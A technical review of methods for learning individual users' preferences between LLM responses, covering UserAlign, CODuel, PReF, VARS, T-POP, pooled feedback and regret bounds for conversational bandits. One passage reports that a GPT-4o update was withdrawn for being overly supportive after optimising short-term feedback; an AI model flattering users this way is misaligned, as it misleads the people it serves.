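UserAlign therefore adds a shortcut. It treats every answer as free of noise and removes from the region all the weight vectors that disagree with it, which is the half-space cut described above. In the running example, suppose it starts with A as the current best and sets S = 1 and ε = 0. (The four drafts are further apart than the paper allows, but rescaling them wouldn't change the cuts.)

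| Comparison | Answer | Conclusion about the weights | Drafts that could still be best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | A | Humour is less than twice brevity | A, B |
| A and B | B | Humour is more than a third of brevity | B |

D is the first challenger because it is the furthest from A. After the first answer, B and C tie as challengers, and the table shows the case where the system picks B. After the second answer, B is the best draft for every weight vector in the region, so UserAlign returns B.

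### What the guarantee covers

For the version without the shortcut, Pădurean and colleagues proved that the value of the returned response is within ε of the best one's, with probability at least 1 − δ. They also bounded the number of comparisons τ before it stops. For a pool of K responses,

τ ≤ O(ΩK² log(ΩK²)), with Ω = S²κ(d + ln(1/δ)) / max(ε, Δ)².

Here Δ is the smallest difference in value between two responses. The number κ is at least 4 and rises as the person's answers become more predictable.

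The bound is far too large to be useful in practice. With the constants from the proof, it exceeds a billion comparisons for 20 responses, 64 features and ε = 0.5, although the pool contains only 190 pairs. The proof limits how often each pair can come up and then sums over all pairs, without accounting for the fact that an answer about one pair can also give information about others.

The version with the shortcut, which was tested on people, has no such guarantee. One wrong answer may exclude θ* from its region.

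### When an answer is wrong

Suppose the person in the example picks A over B by mistake, which would happen 45% of the time, or 12% if θ* were ten times as long. The answers A over D and A over B are consistent with each other, so UserAlign stops and returns A. It can't detect the error because it doesn't present the same pair twice.

When the answers contradict one another and no weight vector fits them all, UserAlign replaces the region with the single point θ̂. No challenger can have a lead at θ̂, so the algorithm stops and returns the response that θ̂ ranks first. If a study requires a fixed number of comparisons, the algorithm continues with randomly chosen challengers.

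In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people's choices were consistent with picking the better response only 80% of the time, though their preferences may be clear and stable during a short session, as Pădurean and colleagues argue. If people pick the better response 80% of the time, a simple knockout, in which the winner of each comparison meets the next response, would find the best of 20 about 20% of the time, hardly better than the 17% for the top of a full ranking. UserAlign may do better than a knockout because it estimates θ̂ from all the answers and can bring back a response that has lost.

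A version of Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm tolerates errors, even persistent ones that asking again wouldn't correct. It finds an approximately correct ranking with on the order of d log² n comparisons, a factor of log n more than the version without error tolerance.

### Choosing pairs when answers are noisy

Noise also changes which pairs are worth asking about. Comparing A with B would settle which is better if answers were noiseless, but noise can make the answer nearly random, and the system can then learn more from another pair.

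Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing x with x′ increases the information matrix V by the outer product of x − x′ with itself, multiplied by the slope of the logistic function at their difference in value. The slope is ¼ when the two responses are equally good and smaller the more their values differ. If V starts as the identity matrix, the squared uncertainty about the difference in value between A and B is 0.40. Comparing A with B reduces it to 0.36, but comparing A with C reduces it to 0.29, because A and C differ much more in humour than A and B do, and the humour weight largely decides whether B beats A.

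*Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out how to divide questions between ratings and comparisons. Both kinds of answer depend on the same θ*, so the paper's algorithm, HyTS-GLB, combines them in one information matrix. It calculates which mix of ratings and comparisons would identify the best arm soonest and chooses its questions to approach that mix. Another version also accounts for the burden of each question, which matters here because a comparison can require twice as much reading as a rating.

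The number of questions grows like T* log(1/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of returning a wrong arm and T* measures how hard the problem is for the given θ*. This growth rate holds only as δ approaches zero, so it doesn't show which ten questions to ask about a dinner note. In experiments, using both kinds of feedback took fewer questions than using either alone.

### Tests with simulated readers

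Pădurean and colleagues first tested UserAlign on readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which received a short description of a person and chose accordingly. They measured the *win-rate*, or how often the reader preferred the returned response to a default one that the model wrote with its randomness turned off. The table compares UserAlign, run until it stopped with ε = 0, with a system that picks pairs at random and then returns the response with the highest estimated value.

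| Task | Pool | UserAlign: comparisons | UserAlign: win-rate | Random pairs: comparisons | Random pairs: win-rate | Without the shortcut, after 199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 20 texts | 19.1 | 98.7% | 20 | 90.0% | 84.7% |
| Travel | 20 texts | 20.7 | 100% | 20 | 85.3% | 76.7% |
| General questions | 20 texts | 21.1 | 96.3% | 20 | 81.6% | 72.5% |
| Game characters | 40 images | 49.3 | 94.7% | 50 | 84.0% | 59.3% |

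Without the shortcut, UserAlign did worse after 199 comparisons than random pairs did after 20 or 50. This fits the calculation above, in which β is so large that the algorithm keeps choosing the response least like the current best.

Because the features allow any ranking of the pool, UserAlign can rule out a response only after it has lost a comparison. With 20 different responses, 19 have to lose, so UserAlign needs at least 19 comparisons when ε = 0. Its average counts are close to that minimum. A knockout tournament takes exactly 19 comparisons, needs no feature vectors, and always finds the best response if the reader never errs.

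The features help when there are fewer comparisons or more responses. With ε = 0.5, UserAlign stopped after an average of 11.4 comparisons on the food questions and still had a win-rate of 100%. With a pool of 1,000 food suggestions, where a knockout would have taken 999 comparisons, UserAlign had a win-rate of 96.7% after 20, against 82.7% for random pairs.

### The study with 960 people

Pădurean and colleagues then recruited 960 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw either a food question, such as what to cook for dinner, or a request for a picture of a video-game hero. Half chose by their own taste, and the other half chose as a persona described to them. They made 10 comparisons between texts or 20 between images, with pairs chosen either by UserAlign or at random. Then they compared the system's choice with the default, without knowing which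 was which. They also judged the choice the system would have made halfway through and a response drawn at random from the pool.

Each combination of task, instructions and method had 120 sessions. The table gives win-rates in per cent, with standard errors in brackets. The last column, calculated from the others, shows UserAlign's lead over random pairs.

| Task | Comparisons | Random response | Random pairs | UserAlign | Lead |
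|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, own taste | 5 | 43.8 (3.2) | 73.3 (4.0) | 79.2 (3.7) | 5.9 (5.4) |
| Food, own taste | 10 | 43.8 (3.2) | 76.7 (3.9) | 85.8 (3.2) | 9.1 (5.0) |
| Food, persona | 5 | 44.2 (3.2) | 71.7 (4.1) | 82.5 (3.5) | 10.8 (5.4) |
| Food, persona | 10 | 44.2 (3.2) | 78.3 (3.8) | 89.2 (2.8) | 10.9 (4.7) |
| Images, own taste | 10 | 42.3 (3.2) | 78.3 (3.8) | 79.8 (3.7) | 1.5 (5.3) |
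| Images, own taste | 20 | 42.3 (3.2) | 79.2 (3.7) | 82.4 (3.5) | 3.2 (5.1) |
| Images, persona | 10 | 46.9 (3.2) | 75.6 (3.9) | 81.7 (3.5) | 6.1 (5.2) |
| Images, persona | 20 | 46.9 (3.2) | 81.5 (3.6) | 90.0 (2.7) | 8.5 (4.5) |

Most of the gain came from asking for any comparisons, even random ones. For food and people's own taste, ten random comparisons raised the win-rate by 32.9 points, from 43.8% to 76.7%. Choosing the pairs adaptively added another 9.1 points, about a fifth of the total gain of 42. For images and people's own taste, adaptivity accounted for 3.2 points of a 40-point gain.

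The effect of asking is over six standard errors for the food questions, so chance can't explain it. The effect of adaptivity is less certain. Its lead of 9.1 points is 1.8 standard errors, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 19, and after five comparisons the lead is only 1.1 standard errors. Averaged over all four groups at the end of their sessions, the lead is 7.9 points with a standard error of 2.4, which is unlikely to be chance, but much of it comes from the people who played a persona. For people choosing by their own taste, the average lead is 6.2 points with a standard error of 3.6, so the study leaves some doubt about whether adaptivity helps in the case that matters most in practice.

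If UserAlign's lead is real, it may come from repeatedly testing the current best response rather than from choosing informative pairs. A system that uses random pairs, by contrast, may return a response the person has never seen. A knockout stopped after ten comparisons would have been a useful control, because it would also keep testing its winner.

The study also had no group that picked a favourite directly from the list. The paper's example food responses are single sentences, such as a suggestion to make chicken stir-fry with vegetables, and most people could read 20 of those in a minute or two. Ten comparisons also show 20 sentences, counting repeats. Pădurean and colleagues point out that picking from the whole pool becomes impractical as it grows, which is clearly true for 1,000 responses but less so for 20 short ones.

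### Counting both displayed answers

UserAlign treats each question separately and counts only the final response. Someone who asks a tutor 24 questions in a row and compares two answers to each of them has to read all 48, so the quality of every answer matters. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, study this situation. They measure *strong regret*, which adds up the loss from both displayed answers:

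r = 2U_best − U₁ − U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the values of the two answers and U_best is the value of the best one available. In the running example, UserAlign's first pair, A and D, has a strong regret of 2 × 1.0 − 0.8 − 0 = 1.2. The best possible pair, B and A, has 0.2. The answers have to differ, so even a system that knows θ* can't avoid that 0.2. Puech and colleagues therefore subtract the unavoidable part and call the rest *excess regret*.

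Their system chooses between six personas, each a set of instructions that makes the model teach in a certain style. For example, one emphasises proofs and another asks guiding questions. A persona's feature vector for a given question has seven numbers. Six indicate which persona it is, and the seventh is another model's estimate of how well the style suits the question. The student's preference vector therefore represents how much they like each style and how much suitability matters to them. The system can compute the features before it writes anything, so it generates only the two answers it shows. *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (2026) also has people compare a champion persona with a challenger, but it aims to return one good persona within a fixed number of comparisons. *T-POP* (2025) uses comparisons to steer the text while the model is writing it.

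### CODuel: learning from earlier people

A new student makes only one comparison per question, which gives the system little information about their preferences. CODuel, the algorithm of Puech and colleagues, therefore starts from the preferences of earlier students. It models these as a mixture of normal distributions, each representing a recurring pattern of preferences. The mixture is the prior for the new student, and CODuel updates it by Bayes' rule after each comparison.

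The prior includes a broad distribution for people unlike anyone seen so far. After n students, its weight is at least 20/(20 + n), which is 50% after 20 students and 6% after 300.

To choose a pair, CODuel adds the expected regret of showing it now to the expected regret over the rest of the session:

J = r̄_now + h × r̄_later,

where h is the number of questions left. For each answer the student might give, it works out how its beliefs would change and which pairs it would then show. A pair that costs more now can win if the answer is likely to improve later choices. On the last question h is zero, so CODuel shows the two answers it expects to be best.

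A prior learned from other people can mislead the system about someone with unusual tastes. CODuel therefore runs a second learner that uses only the current student's answers. CODuel relies on the prior only after at least eight students, and only while the prior predicts completed students' choices better than the second learner does.

### Results on TutorDuel

Puech and colleagues built a benchmark called TutorDuel to test this. It contains questions, answers in the six styles and choices by simulated students. The algorithms started with no data and ran on 350 students one after another, with 24 questions per student. There were three groups of students: one built from eight handwritten profiles, one with 350 different combinations of traits, and one that added quirks such as a dislike of numbered lists. The table shows how much of the excess regret of random pairs each method removed.

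| Method | Eight profiles | Combined traits | With quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLSTIM, learns each student alone | 33% | 28% | 28% |
| COLDB, groups similar students | 22% | 38% | 38% |
| CODuel without earlier students | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Best fixed pair for each student, in hindsight | 76% | 66% | 68% |
| Best linear rule for each student, in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

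CODuel did best of the real methods, but a linear rule fitted to each student afterwards removed nearly twice as much. Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because CODuel has to learn the student's taste as it goes, while the fitted rule reflects that taste from the first question.

Data from earlier students accounted for most of the improvement. Without the population learned from them, CODuel's excess regret was 29% to 31% higher. Looking ahead to future questions hardly mattered. On the students used for development, always showing the two answers with the highest expected value raised excess regret by only about 0.5%, which could be chance. A single normal distribution did as well as the mixture.

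This result weakens the case for choosing informative pairs, at least when there are only six styles and every displayed answer counts. The system already learns something about the student by comparing the two most promising answers, so showing a less promising one is worthwhile only if the extra information makes up for the worse answer. The result doesn't contradict those for UserAlign, which has no penalty for showing a bad response.

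When students had nothing in common, CODuel's regret was within 1% of the regret of a version that didn't use earlier students. In a numerical simulation with such students, removing the check on the prior raised regret by 13%.

### Are the simulated students realistic?

TutorDuel simulates students with a language model, GPT-6 Luna, which read a written profile and chose between two answers. Puech and colleagues sampled 16 choices for each pair and reversed the order of the answers half the time, because the model tended to choose whichever came first. They used these choices to fit the values from which they calculated regret. The benchmark therefore tests how well an algorithm learns the model's preferences.

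As a check, two of the authors read the profiles and judged 204 of the comparisons. The model agreed with one of them 74.0% of the time and with the other 73.0%, while the two agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. The model's agreement rate was 3.9 points higher on average (95% interval −2.5 to 10.0), so it agreed with the authors about as well as they agreed with each other. However, one of the two had written the student profiles, and both were guessing what a described student would like. The check supports the model's judgments based on the profiles, but real students who fit those profiles might choose differently.

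CODuel also came first when another model, Jev, simulated the students. It removed 59%, 55% and 53% of the excess regret in the three groups, compared with 45%, 44% and 40% for the best competing method in each group.

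## Using learned preferences to change what the model writes

Suppose the person who wanted a note declining dinner next asks for a thank-you letter. The four drafts won't help, but the weights the system learned for this person on brevity and humour may still apply. The system can have the model write several letters and return the one with the highest estimated value. It can also influence the writing itself, by putting the person's preferences into the prompt or changing the model's choice of words as it writes. CODuel chooses between six fixed personas, which goes only a little beyond picking from a pool of responses.

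### Reward factorization: a few numbers per person

An embedding with 64 or more numbers gives the system 64 or more weights to learn. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learn a much smaller set of features from people's choices. Their method, PReF, gives response y to prompt x the value

r_i(x, y) = λ_i·φ(x, y)

for person i. This is the linear model in different symbols. The preference vector is λ_i, and φ(x, y) is a feature vector that a small language model computes. Each of its entries is a *base reward function*. The experiments used six or eight of them.

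To see where the base functions come from, suppose three readers judge the same pairs of dinner notes. The table shows how much more each reader values the first draft than the second.

| Reader | A over C | A over D | B over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about brevity | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Cares only about humour | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| The person in the running example | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

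The third row is 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. If readers differ only in how they weigh brevity and humour, two features can reproduce the whole table, however many readers and pairs it has. PReF infers the features and each reader's weights from such a table.

In practice, the only data are the readers' choices between drafts, and these leave most of the table empty. In one of the two datasets, they filled about 3% of it. PReF computes an initial estimate with singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a table with a few factors. It then adjusts the features and weights together to maximise the Bradley-Terry likelihood, with a penalty on long preference vectors. Without the initial estimate, results varied much more between training runs.

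The solution isn't unique, because "brevity plus humour" and "brevity minus humour" would reproduce the table just as well as "brevity" and "humour". A base function therefore needn't match any attribute that people have a word for, so the system sometimes has to show examples instead of asking about it directly.

### Questions for a new person

For a new user, PReF keeps the base functions fixed and estimates only λ from pairwise comparisons. Like ConDuel-MaxInp, it selects the pair whose difference in value is most uncertain, but it also weights each earlier comparison in the information matrix by the slope of the logistic function.

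The system can also have the model write a new pair for the person to compare. The least-known direction is ν, the eigenvector of the information matrix with the smallest eigenvalue, so the ideal pair has features ν/2 and −ν/2. After one comparison of A with D, which differ by (1.6, −0.8), ν is (0.45, 0.89). The model would write one note a little shorter and funnier than average and another a little longer and more serious. No two drafts in the original pool differ in exactly that direction.

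In simulation, 15 questions chosen for their uncertainty worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The confidence region in the paper's proof grows exponentially with the number of features, but this doesn't change which questions are chosen, because the same factor multiplies the uncertainty of every pair.

### From weights to text

PReF does not change the model's parameters. In one set of tests, it generated several responses with a model and returned the one with the highest λ·φ. In another, it used value-augmented sampling, which makes words more likely if they are expected to lead to a higher reward.

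The first tests used 84 simulated users with two traits each, such as "concise" and "formal". PReF's responses beat the model's ordinary ones 77% of the time after five comparisons, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. A competing method, VPL, which uses a neural network to turn a person's answers into a vector, did about as well after five comparisons but won only 80% of the time after both ten and 20.

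The second test used a model to simulate the choices of about 1,500 real people from their profiles in a dataset called PRISM. PReF won 76.7% of the time after five comparisons. Each person had also written instructions for how an LLM should behave, and putting those in the prompt won 61.9% of the time. Like Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, this favours choices over instructions. But the model that simulated the choices had read each person's whole profile, and the instructions were only one part of it.

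Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. The system learned from the first 15 comparisons. In the other 15, one response was GPT-4o's default and the other was personalised. Volunteers chose the personalised response in 67% of these comparisons, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

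The researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, so they had it revise each default answer in many random styles and picked the revision with the highest estimated value. The study therefore tested selection from a pool, but with a new pool for every prompt. Unlike the UserAlign study, it shows that preferences learned on some prompts can help with others.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from personalisation, because no group received a random revision or the revision that a shared reward function would pick. Some revisions may have been better for everyone. In the paper's breakdown of 25 volunteers, some preferred the personalised response almost every time and others were close to indifferent. This variation makes the interval about twice as wide as it would be for 375 independent choices. The base functions came entirely from simulated users, so they may have missed what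 the indifferent volunteers cared about.

### Choosing which preferences go into the prompt

A system can also describe the person's preferences to the model in words. After many conversations there may be too many to include, so the system has to select the relevant ones. VARS (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026, *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*) uses a preference vector to help select them.

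A small model reads the conversation and writes notes such as "when coding, include type hints". It finds 97.5% of the preferences, but only 37.7% of what it extracts is correct. For each new request, VARS scores the stored notes by

relevance + z·v,

where v is a vector of 256 numbers for the note and z is the person's vector. The notes with the highest scores go into the prompt. One part of z lasts from session to session, and the other starts again from zero each time.

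VARS learns z without asking questions. It looks for words in the person's next message, counting "redo" as a bad sign and "thanks" as a good one, and turns them into a reward r. Then it changes z by an amount proportional to

g(r − b)(v_chosen − μ).

Here b is the person's usual reward, v_chosen is the average vector of the notes in the prompt, and μ is the average vector that the current scores would predict. The factor g shrinks the change when the notes probably didn't cause the reaction. If the person says "thanks" after a reply that used a note about jokes, similar notes will score higher next time.

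The tests used 60 simulated users with an average of 43 preferences each. Every user worked through 60 sessions of mathematics and programming. The tests measured user effort in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

| System | Tasks solved | Ran out of turns | User's tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 194 |
| Notes chosen without z | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188 |
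| Written summaries of earlier sessions | 54.4% | 28.8% | 208 |
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 233 |

Compared with written summaries, VARS mainly saved effort. The difference in tasks solved could easily be due to chance. Hao and colleagues report significant reductions in timeouts and user tokens, but they used one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.09 for timeouts and 0.04 for user tokens.

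The much larger gap between VARS and the same system without z is hard to explain. After 60 sessions, the long-term part of z had an average length of 0.0033. If the note vectors have a length of about 1, as is usual for embeddings, this part changes a note's score by a few thousandths at most, unless VARS gives it a very large weight. The short-term part may matter more. In a smaller test with 150 sessions, the system solved 74.0% of tasks with both parts and 70.0% with neither, a difference of six sessions.

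### Steering the model word by word

T-POP changes the text while the model is writing it. A language model normally gives every possible next token a probability. T-POP takes the most likely ones, 40 by default, and adds a reward to each:

score(v) = π(v) + ω r(text so far + v),

where π(v) is the model's probability for token v, r is the learned reward, and ω sets how much the reward counts. Suppose the note so far reads "I can't come because", and the model gives "I" a probability of 0.5 and "my" 0.2. If the rewards are 0.1 and 0.5 and ω is 1, the totals are 0.6 and 0.7. T-POP writes "my", perhaps on the way to a joke about a goldfish.

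The system writes two answers at once. For the first, it picks the token with the highest score at every step. For the second, it adds an uncertainty bonus to the score so that the person's choice between them will be informative. It then retrains r on all the choices so far, using the Bradley-Terry model.

The reward r comes from a small neural network, so the person's taste doesn't have to be linear in the embedding. The uncertainty bonus uses the network's gradient instead of a feature vector. If r were linear, the bonus would be the same uncertainty measure that ConDuel-MaxInp uses. One weakness is that r is trained on complete answers but used to score unfinished ones.

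*T-POP* tested its method on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o played users who each wanted one kind of answer (creative, verbose, concise or uplifting) and also judged the results. After 100 rounds of training, T-POP's answers beat the unmodified model's 94.2% of the time. Stating the preference in the prompt beat the unmodified model 88.6% of the time on average, and for "concise" the two methods tied at 87.9%. A person who knows what to ask for can therefore write one sentence instead of making many comparisons. On one of the "concise" tasks, however, two other judges gave T-POP higher win rates than the prompt, with 98.2% against 73.4% from one judge and 90.9% against 81.4% from the other.

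A separate reward model also scored the answers. On that task, the score rose from 0.39 for the unmodified model to 0.56 after five comparisons and 0.63 after ten. The uncertainty bonus seemed to help, since the score after 20 comparisons was 0.64 with it and 0.51 when the second answer was an ordinary sample from the model. T-POP scored 14.7% higher on average than AMULET, the strongest competing method, though the two were practically tied on Llama.

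A test with reversed choices casts doubt on these scores. When the researchers reversed half of the user's choices at random, the score fell only from 0.656 to 0.610, compared with 0.451 for an untrained reward. Choices that are wrong half the time contain no information about what the user wants. Even with 90% reversed, which should teach the system the opposite preference, the score was 0.493, still above the untrained reward. Much of the gain on this measure therefore seems to come from something other than the user's choices, although the paper presents the results as robustness to moderate noise.

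Steering can also make the text worse. Raising ω from 1 to 2 or 5 lowered the scores because the system favored reward over coherent writing. A response picked from a pool is at least something the model would normally write. T-POP was also slower, taking 23 seconds per answer versus AMULET's 11, and the researchers didn't test it on people.

### What deployed assistants ask

Some commercial assistants ask clarifying questions before long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may ask about the user's goals before starting a research report. It also shows a plan the user can edit.

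Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can ask multiple-choice questions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude writes up to four questions at a time, each with two to four options, and waits for the answers. Developers can turn on previews for visual choices such as page layouts, so that the user can compare examples as well as descriptions. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) explains that answering questions in plain text seemed to take too long. The developers first tried attaching questions to a finished plan, but the answers could contradict the plan.

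Other products show two answers and ask which is better. Google's *Feedback* describes occasional side-by-side comparisons in AI Studio, its website for developers. *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes ChatGPT's version: "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." According to the post, the two answers were sometimes almost identical and sometimes both wrong. Another post, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, quotes a prompt about "a new version of ChatGPT", which suggests that some of these comparisons test the model rather than the user's taste.

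In these company documents, a language model writes its own questions, and user feedback goes towards improving the product. Google says it uses votes to improve its products and machine-learning technology. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if someone gives feedback, such as a thumbs up, the whole conversation may go into training. None of the documents mentions a conversational bandit, or any algorithm that keeps a preference vector for each user and picks the most informative question, though companies may use such methods without publishing them.

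### What happens to differing preferences in a shared model

Training a model on everyone's feedback changes its parameters, which changes the answers all its users get. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o four days after introducing it. The company said it had focused "too much on short-term feedback", which made the chatbot overly supportive, ABC 17 News reported.

Pooling also hides disagreement. Suppose 60% of readers care only about brevity and 40% only about humour, and each reader chooses between draft A, which is brief, and draft C, which is funny, according to their taste 90% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model of one reader, the drafts differ in value by 2.2, in favour of either A or C. In the pooled answers, A wins 58% of the time, so a single model of all readers gives a difference of only 0.3, a weak preference for A that describes neither group.

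If the pool also contains B, the shared reward ranks B highest. B beats A in 55% of the pooled comparisons and C in 63%, although it is neither group's favourite. If the readers never made mistakes, A would beat both B and C 60% of the time and come first, so the winner depends on how consistently people choose as well as on what they like. A system that fits each reader separately can do much better after a single question. If someone picks A over C, the probability that they belong to the brevity group rises from 60% to 93%.

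Pooling people's preferences can remove conflicts between them. OpenAI's CoVal dataset records people's criteria for good answers to particular prompts. The full version keeps conflicting criteria, while a shorter version keeps four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. The design of feedback tools also affects whose preferences count. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a case study, argues that ChatGPT's feedback tools amplify some perspectives and marginalise others.

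Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with a single reward function trained on everyone's choices. PReF's win rate was around 10% higher on PRISM and over 25% higher on the users with two traits each. The larger gain is unsurprising because those users had opposite traits by design, so a shared reward function had little to learn. A separate reward model for each person was impractical because it needed more than 500 comparisons to perform well.

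PReF also learns from pooled data, but it keeps track of who made each choice, so it can use disagreement to learn how people differ. This requires several people to judge the same pairs of responses. Most preference datasets lack this overlap, and even PRISM lacked it until PReF added simulated choices.

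## Do questions lower regret?

In most of the experiments so far, algorithms that asked about attributes ended with less regret than LinUCB. Their designers also offer proofs of regret bounds, which are formulas that regret stays below with high probability, whatever the person's taste. If questions lowered the bound, that would be a reason to ask them that doesn't depend on any dataset.

The table lists the bounds from Liu and colleagues, Dai and colleagues, and *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback*, without constant factors. Here d is the number of features, K is the size of the pool, T is the number of rounds, and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

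| Algorithm | Regret bound | Questions | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | d√T log T | None | Linear values; the pool may change every round |
| Phased elimination | √(dT), times a logarithmic factor | None | Linear values; fixed finite pool |
| ConUCB | d√T log T | At most one per round | Each answer reflects the average of the key-term's responses |
| ConLinUCB-BS | √(dT log T / λ_B) | Fewer than one per round | Key-terms span all d dimensions |
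| CLiSK | √(dT log T) + d | Fewer than one per round | Perturbing a key-term adds no noise to the answer |
| CLiME | √(dT log T) | Up to κd/c² per round | Some key-term lies close to every direction |
| MACO, one device | √(dT log(K log T/δ)) | Up to 1/β² per showing | Fixed finite pool; some key-term lies close to every direction |
| MACO, m devices | √(dmT log(Km log T/δ)) in total | Up to 1/β² per showing | The same, and all devices share θ* |
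| HyConUCB | d√(s̄T/(1 + η/v̄)) | ρ per round | Comparisons of key-terms cover all d dimensions |

The later conversational bandits have a regret bound of order √(dT), which with 64 features is an eighth of LinUCB's d√T. Phased elimination has the same √(dT) bound without asking any questions, so the smaller bound doesn't show that questions lower regret.

### Where d√T and √(dT) come from

LinUCB shows the response with the highest optimistic score. If the confidence region contains θ*, the best response's true value can't exceed that score, and the shown response's true value lies at most two uncertainty bonuses below it. The loss in one round is therefore at most

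2α √(xᵀV⁻¹x).

The first source of growth is α, which grows as √(d log T) because the confidence region must contain θ* in every direction at once.

The other is the sum of the square roots over all rounds. Write u for xᵀV⁻¹x. Each showing multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + u. When the system first shows A, for example, u is 1 and the determinant rises from 1 to 2. With λ = 1 and feature vectors of length 1, the eigenvalues of V add up to d + T after T rounds, so the determinant can't exceed (1 + T/d)^d. Taking logarithms gives

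Σ ln(1 + u) ≤ d ln(1 + T/d).

For two features and 100 rounds, the right-hand side is 7.9, so the system can be very uncertain about what it shows in a few rounds, but not in all 100. The sum of the square roots is largest when the uncertainty is spread evenly over the rounds, and then it grows as √(dT log T). Multiplying by α gives d√T log T.

Phased elimination lowers regret by a factor of √d because its estimates have to be accurate only for the K responses in the pool, not in every direction. Before each phase, it also decides how many times to show each response, so noise in that phase's ratings can't affect what it shows. The safety margin then grows with √(log K) instead of √d, and for 40 responses log K is only 3.7. After n showings under a G-optimal design, each estimate is off by about √(d/n), and the surviving responses are worse than the best by at most a few times that amount.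 The next phase has 4n showings, so its regret is some multiple of √(dn). The last phase dominates the total, which is about √(dT).

### Is ConUCB's bound smaller than LinUCB's?

Zhang and colleagues say they proved a smaller regret bound for ConUCB than for LinUCB. Liu and colleagues say that the two bounds have the same order and that ConUCB offers no substantial theoretical improvement.

Let w be the weight that ConUCB gives to reactions, written η in the formula for its estimate. The theorem requires w ≤ ½. As T grows, the ratio of ConUCB's published bound to LinUCB's approaches √w. The two bounds then differ only by a constant factor, so both statements could be true.

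However, the questions don't produce the constant. The number of questions, b(T), appears in the bound only inside a logarithm, and asking more of them makes the bound larger. If ConUCB asked one question in a million rounds, it would be almost the same as LinUCB with a different penalty on long vectors. Its bound would still be lower than LinUCB's by a factor close to √w, even though changing the penalty can't remove noise from the reactions.

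The mistake seems to be in a lemma about the width of ConUCB's confidence interval, whose margin for noise in the reactions is too small by a factor of √w. With one feature, a preference weight of 1, w = 0.01, one question and a million reactions, the lemma allows an error of about 0.6 standard deviations. The error should stay within that limit 95% of the time, but it does so less than half the time. With a wide enough margin, ConUCB's regret bound is no better than LinUCB's.

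### The eigenvalue in later bounds

Wang and colleagues originally gave ConLinUCB-BS a regret bound of √(dT log T), treating λ_B as a constant. Here λ_B is the smallest eigenvalue of the average outer product x̃x̃ᵀ over the key-terms in the spanner. Liu and colleagues point out that λ_B can't stay constant as d grows. If every key-term's vector has length 1, the d eigenvalues add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/d. The full bound has a factor of 1/√λ_B, which is then at least √d, or 8 with 64 features. Including that factor makes the bound d√(T log T) at best.

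The same arithmetic applies to CLiME, although Liu and colleagues don't apply it there. CLiME keeps every eigenvalue of V above κt, so their sum must reach κdt. Each response shown or question asked adds only 1 to that sum. With 64 features and κ = 0.3, the sum must be about 19 times the number of rounds, which takes about 18 questions per round. Liu and colleagues' appendix allows for up to κdt/c² questions by round t.

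CLiME's full regret bound is proportional to √(dT log T / κ). If CLiME could ask at most one question per round, κ could be no larger than about 2/d, and the bound would be of order d√(T log T), close to LinUCB's. In the experiments, the number of questions grew only logarithmically, which implies that κ was at most about 1/50 for the synthetic data, which has 50 features. The proven rate for the algorithm as tested is therefore also about d√T. The proof also leaves out the same cross terms as MACO's proof.

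CLiSK asks less than one question per round. Its √d improvement comes instead from its perturbed vectors, which get longer as d grows, because longer vectors provide more information in the model. If CLiSK rescaled the perturbed vectors to length 1, the smallest eigenvalue would again be at most 1/d, and the bound would return to d√T.

### A floor that questions cannot remove

For a fixed pool, an algorithm can achieve √(dT) regret without asking questions. Chu and colleagues achieved the same rate in 2011, also without questions, for finite pools that change from round to round. Dai and colleagues themselves attribute MACO's single-device rate to phased elimination.

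MACO's bound for several devices improves on running phased elimination separately on each one. Four separate devices would have a total regret of about 4√(dT), and sharing data halves it. Fed-PE asks no questions and has a bound of the same order, so the saving comes from combining the ratings rather than from asking questions.

Dai and colleagues proved that no use of questions can beat √(dT) regret if the system asks at most one question per round. Suppose the pool has d responses, each with a feature of its own. The first is worth Δ and the others are worth nothing. In T rounds the system collects T reactions and at most T answers, so at least one of the other d − 1 responses gets no more than 2T/(d − 1) of these observations. If that response were worth 2Δ instead, the system would need on the order of 1/Δ² observations to detect the difference. Setting Δ = √((d − 1)/T) makes the two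 cases too hard to tell apart. The system may then choose the wrong response, which adds Δ of regret per round, or about √(dT) in total.

The argument also shows how much questions can help. With ρ questions per round, the neglected response receives up to (1 + ρ)T/(d − 1) observations, and the floor becomes

√((d − 1)T / (1 + ρ)).

Asking one question per round lowers regret by 29%, and asking one every five rounds lowers it by 9%, assuming that an answer carries no more information than the user's reaction to a response. Regret would grow at a different rate only if the number of questions per round increased with d or T.

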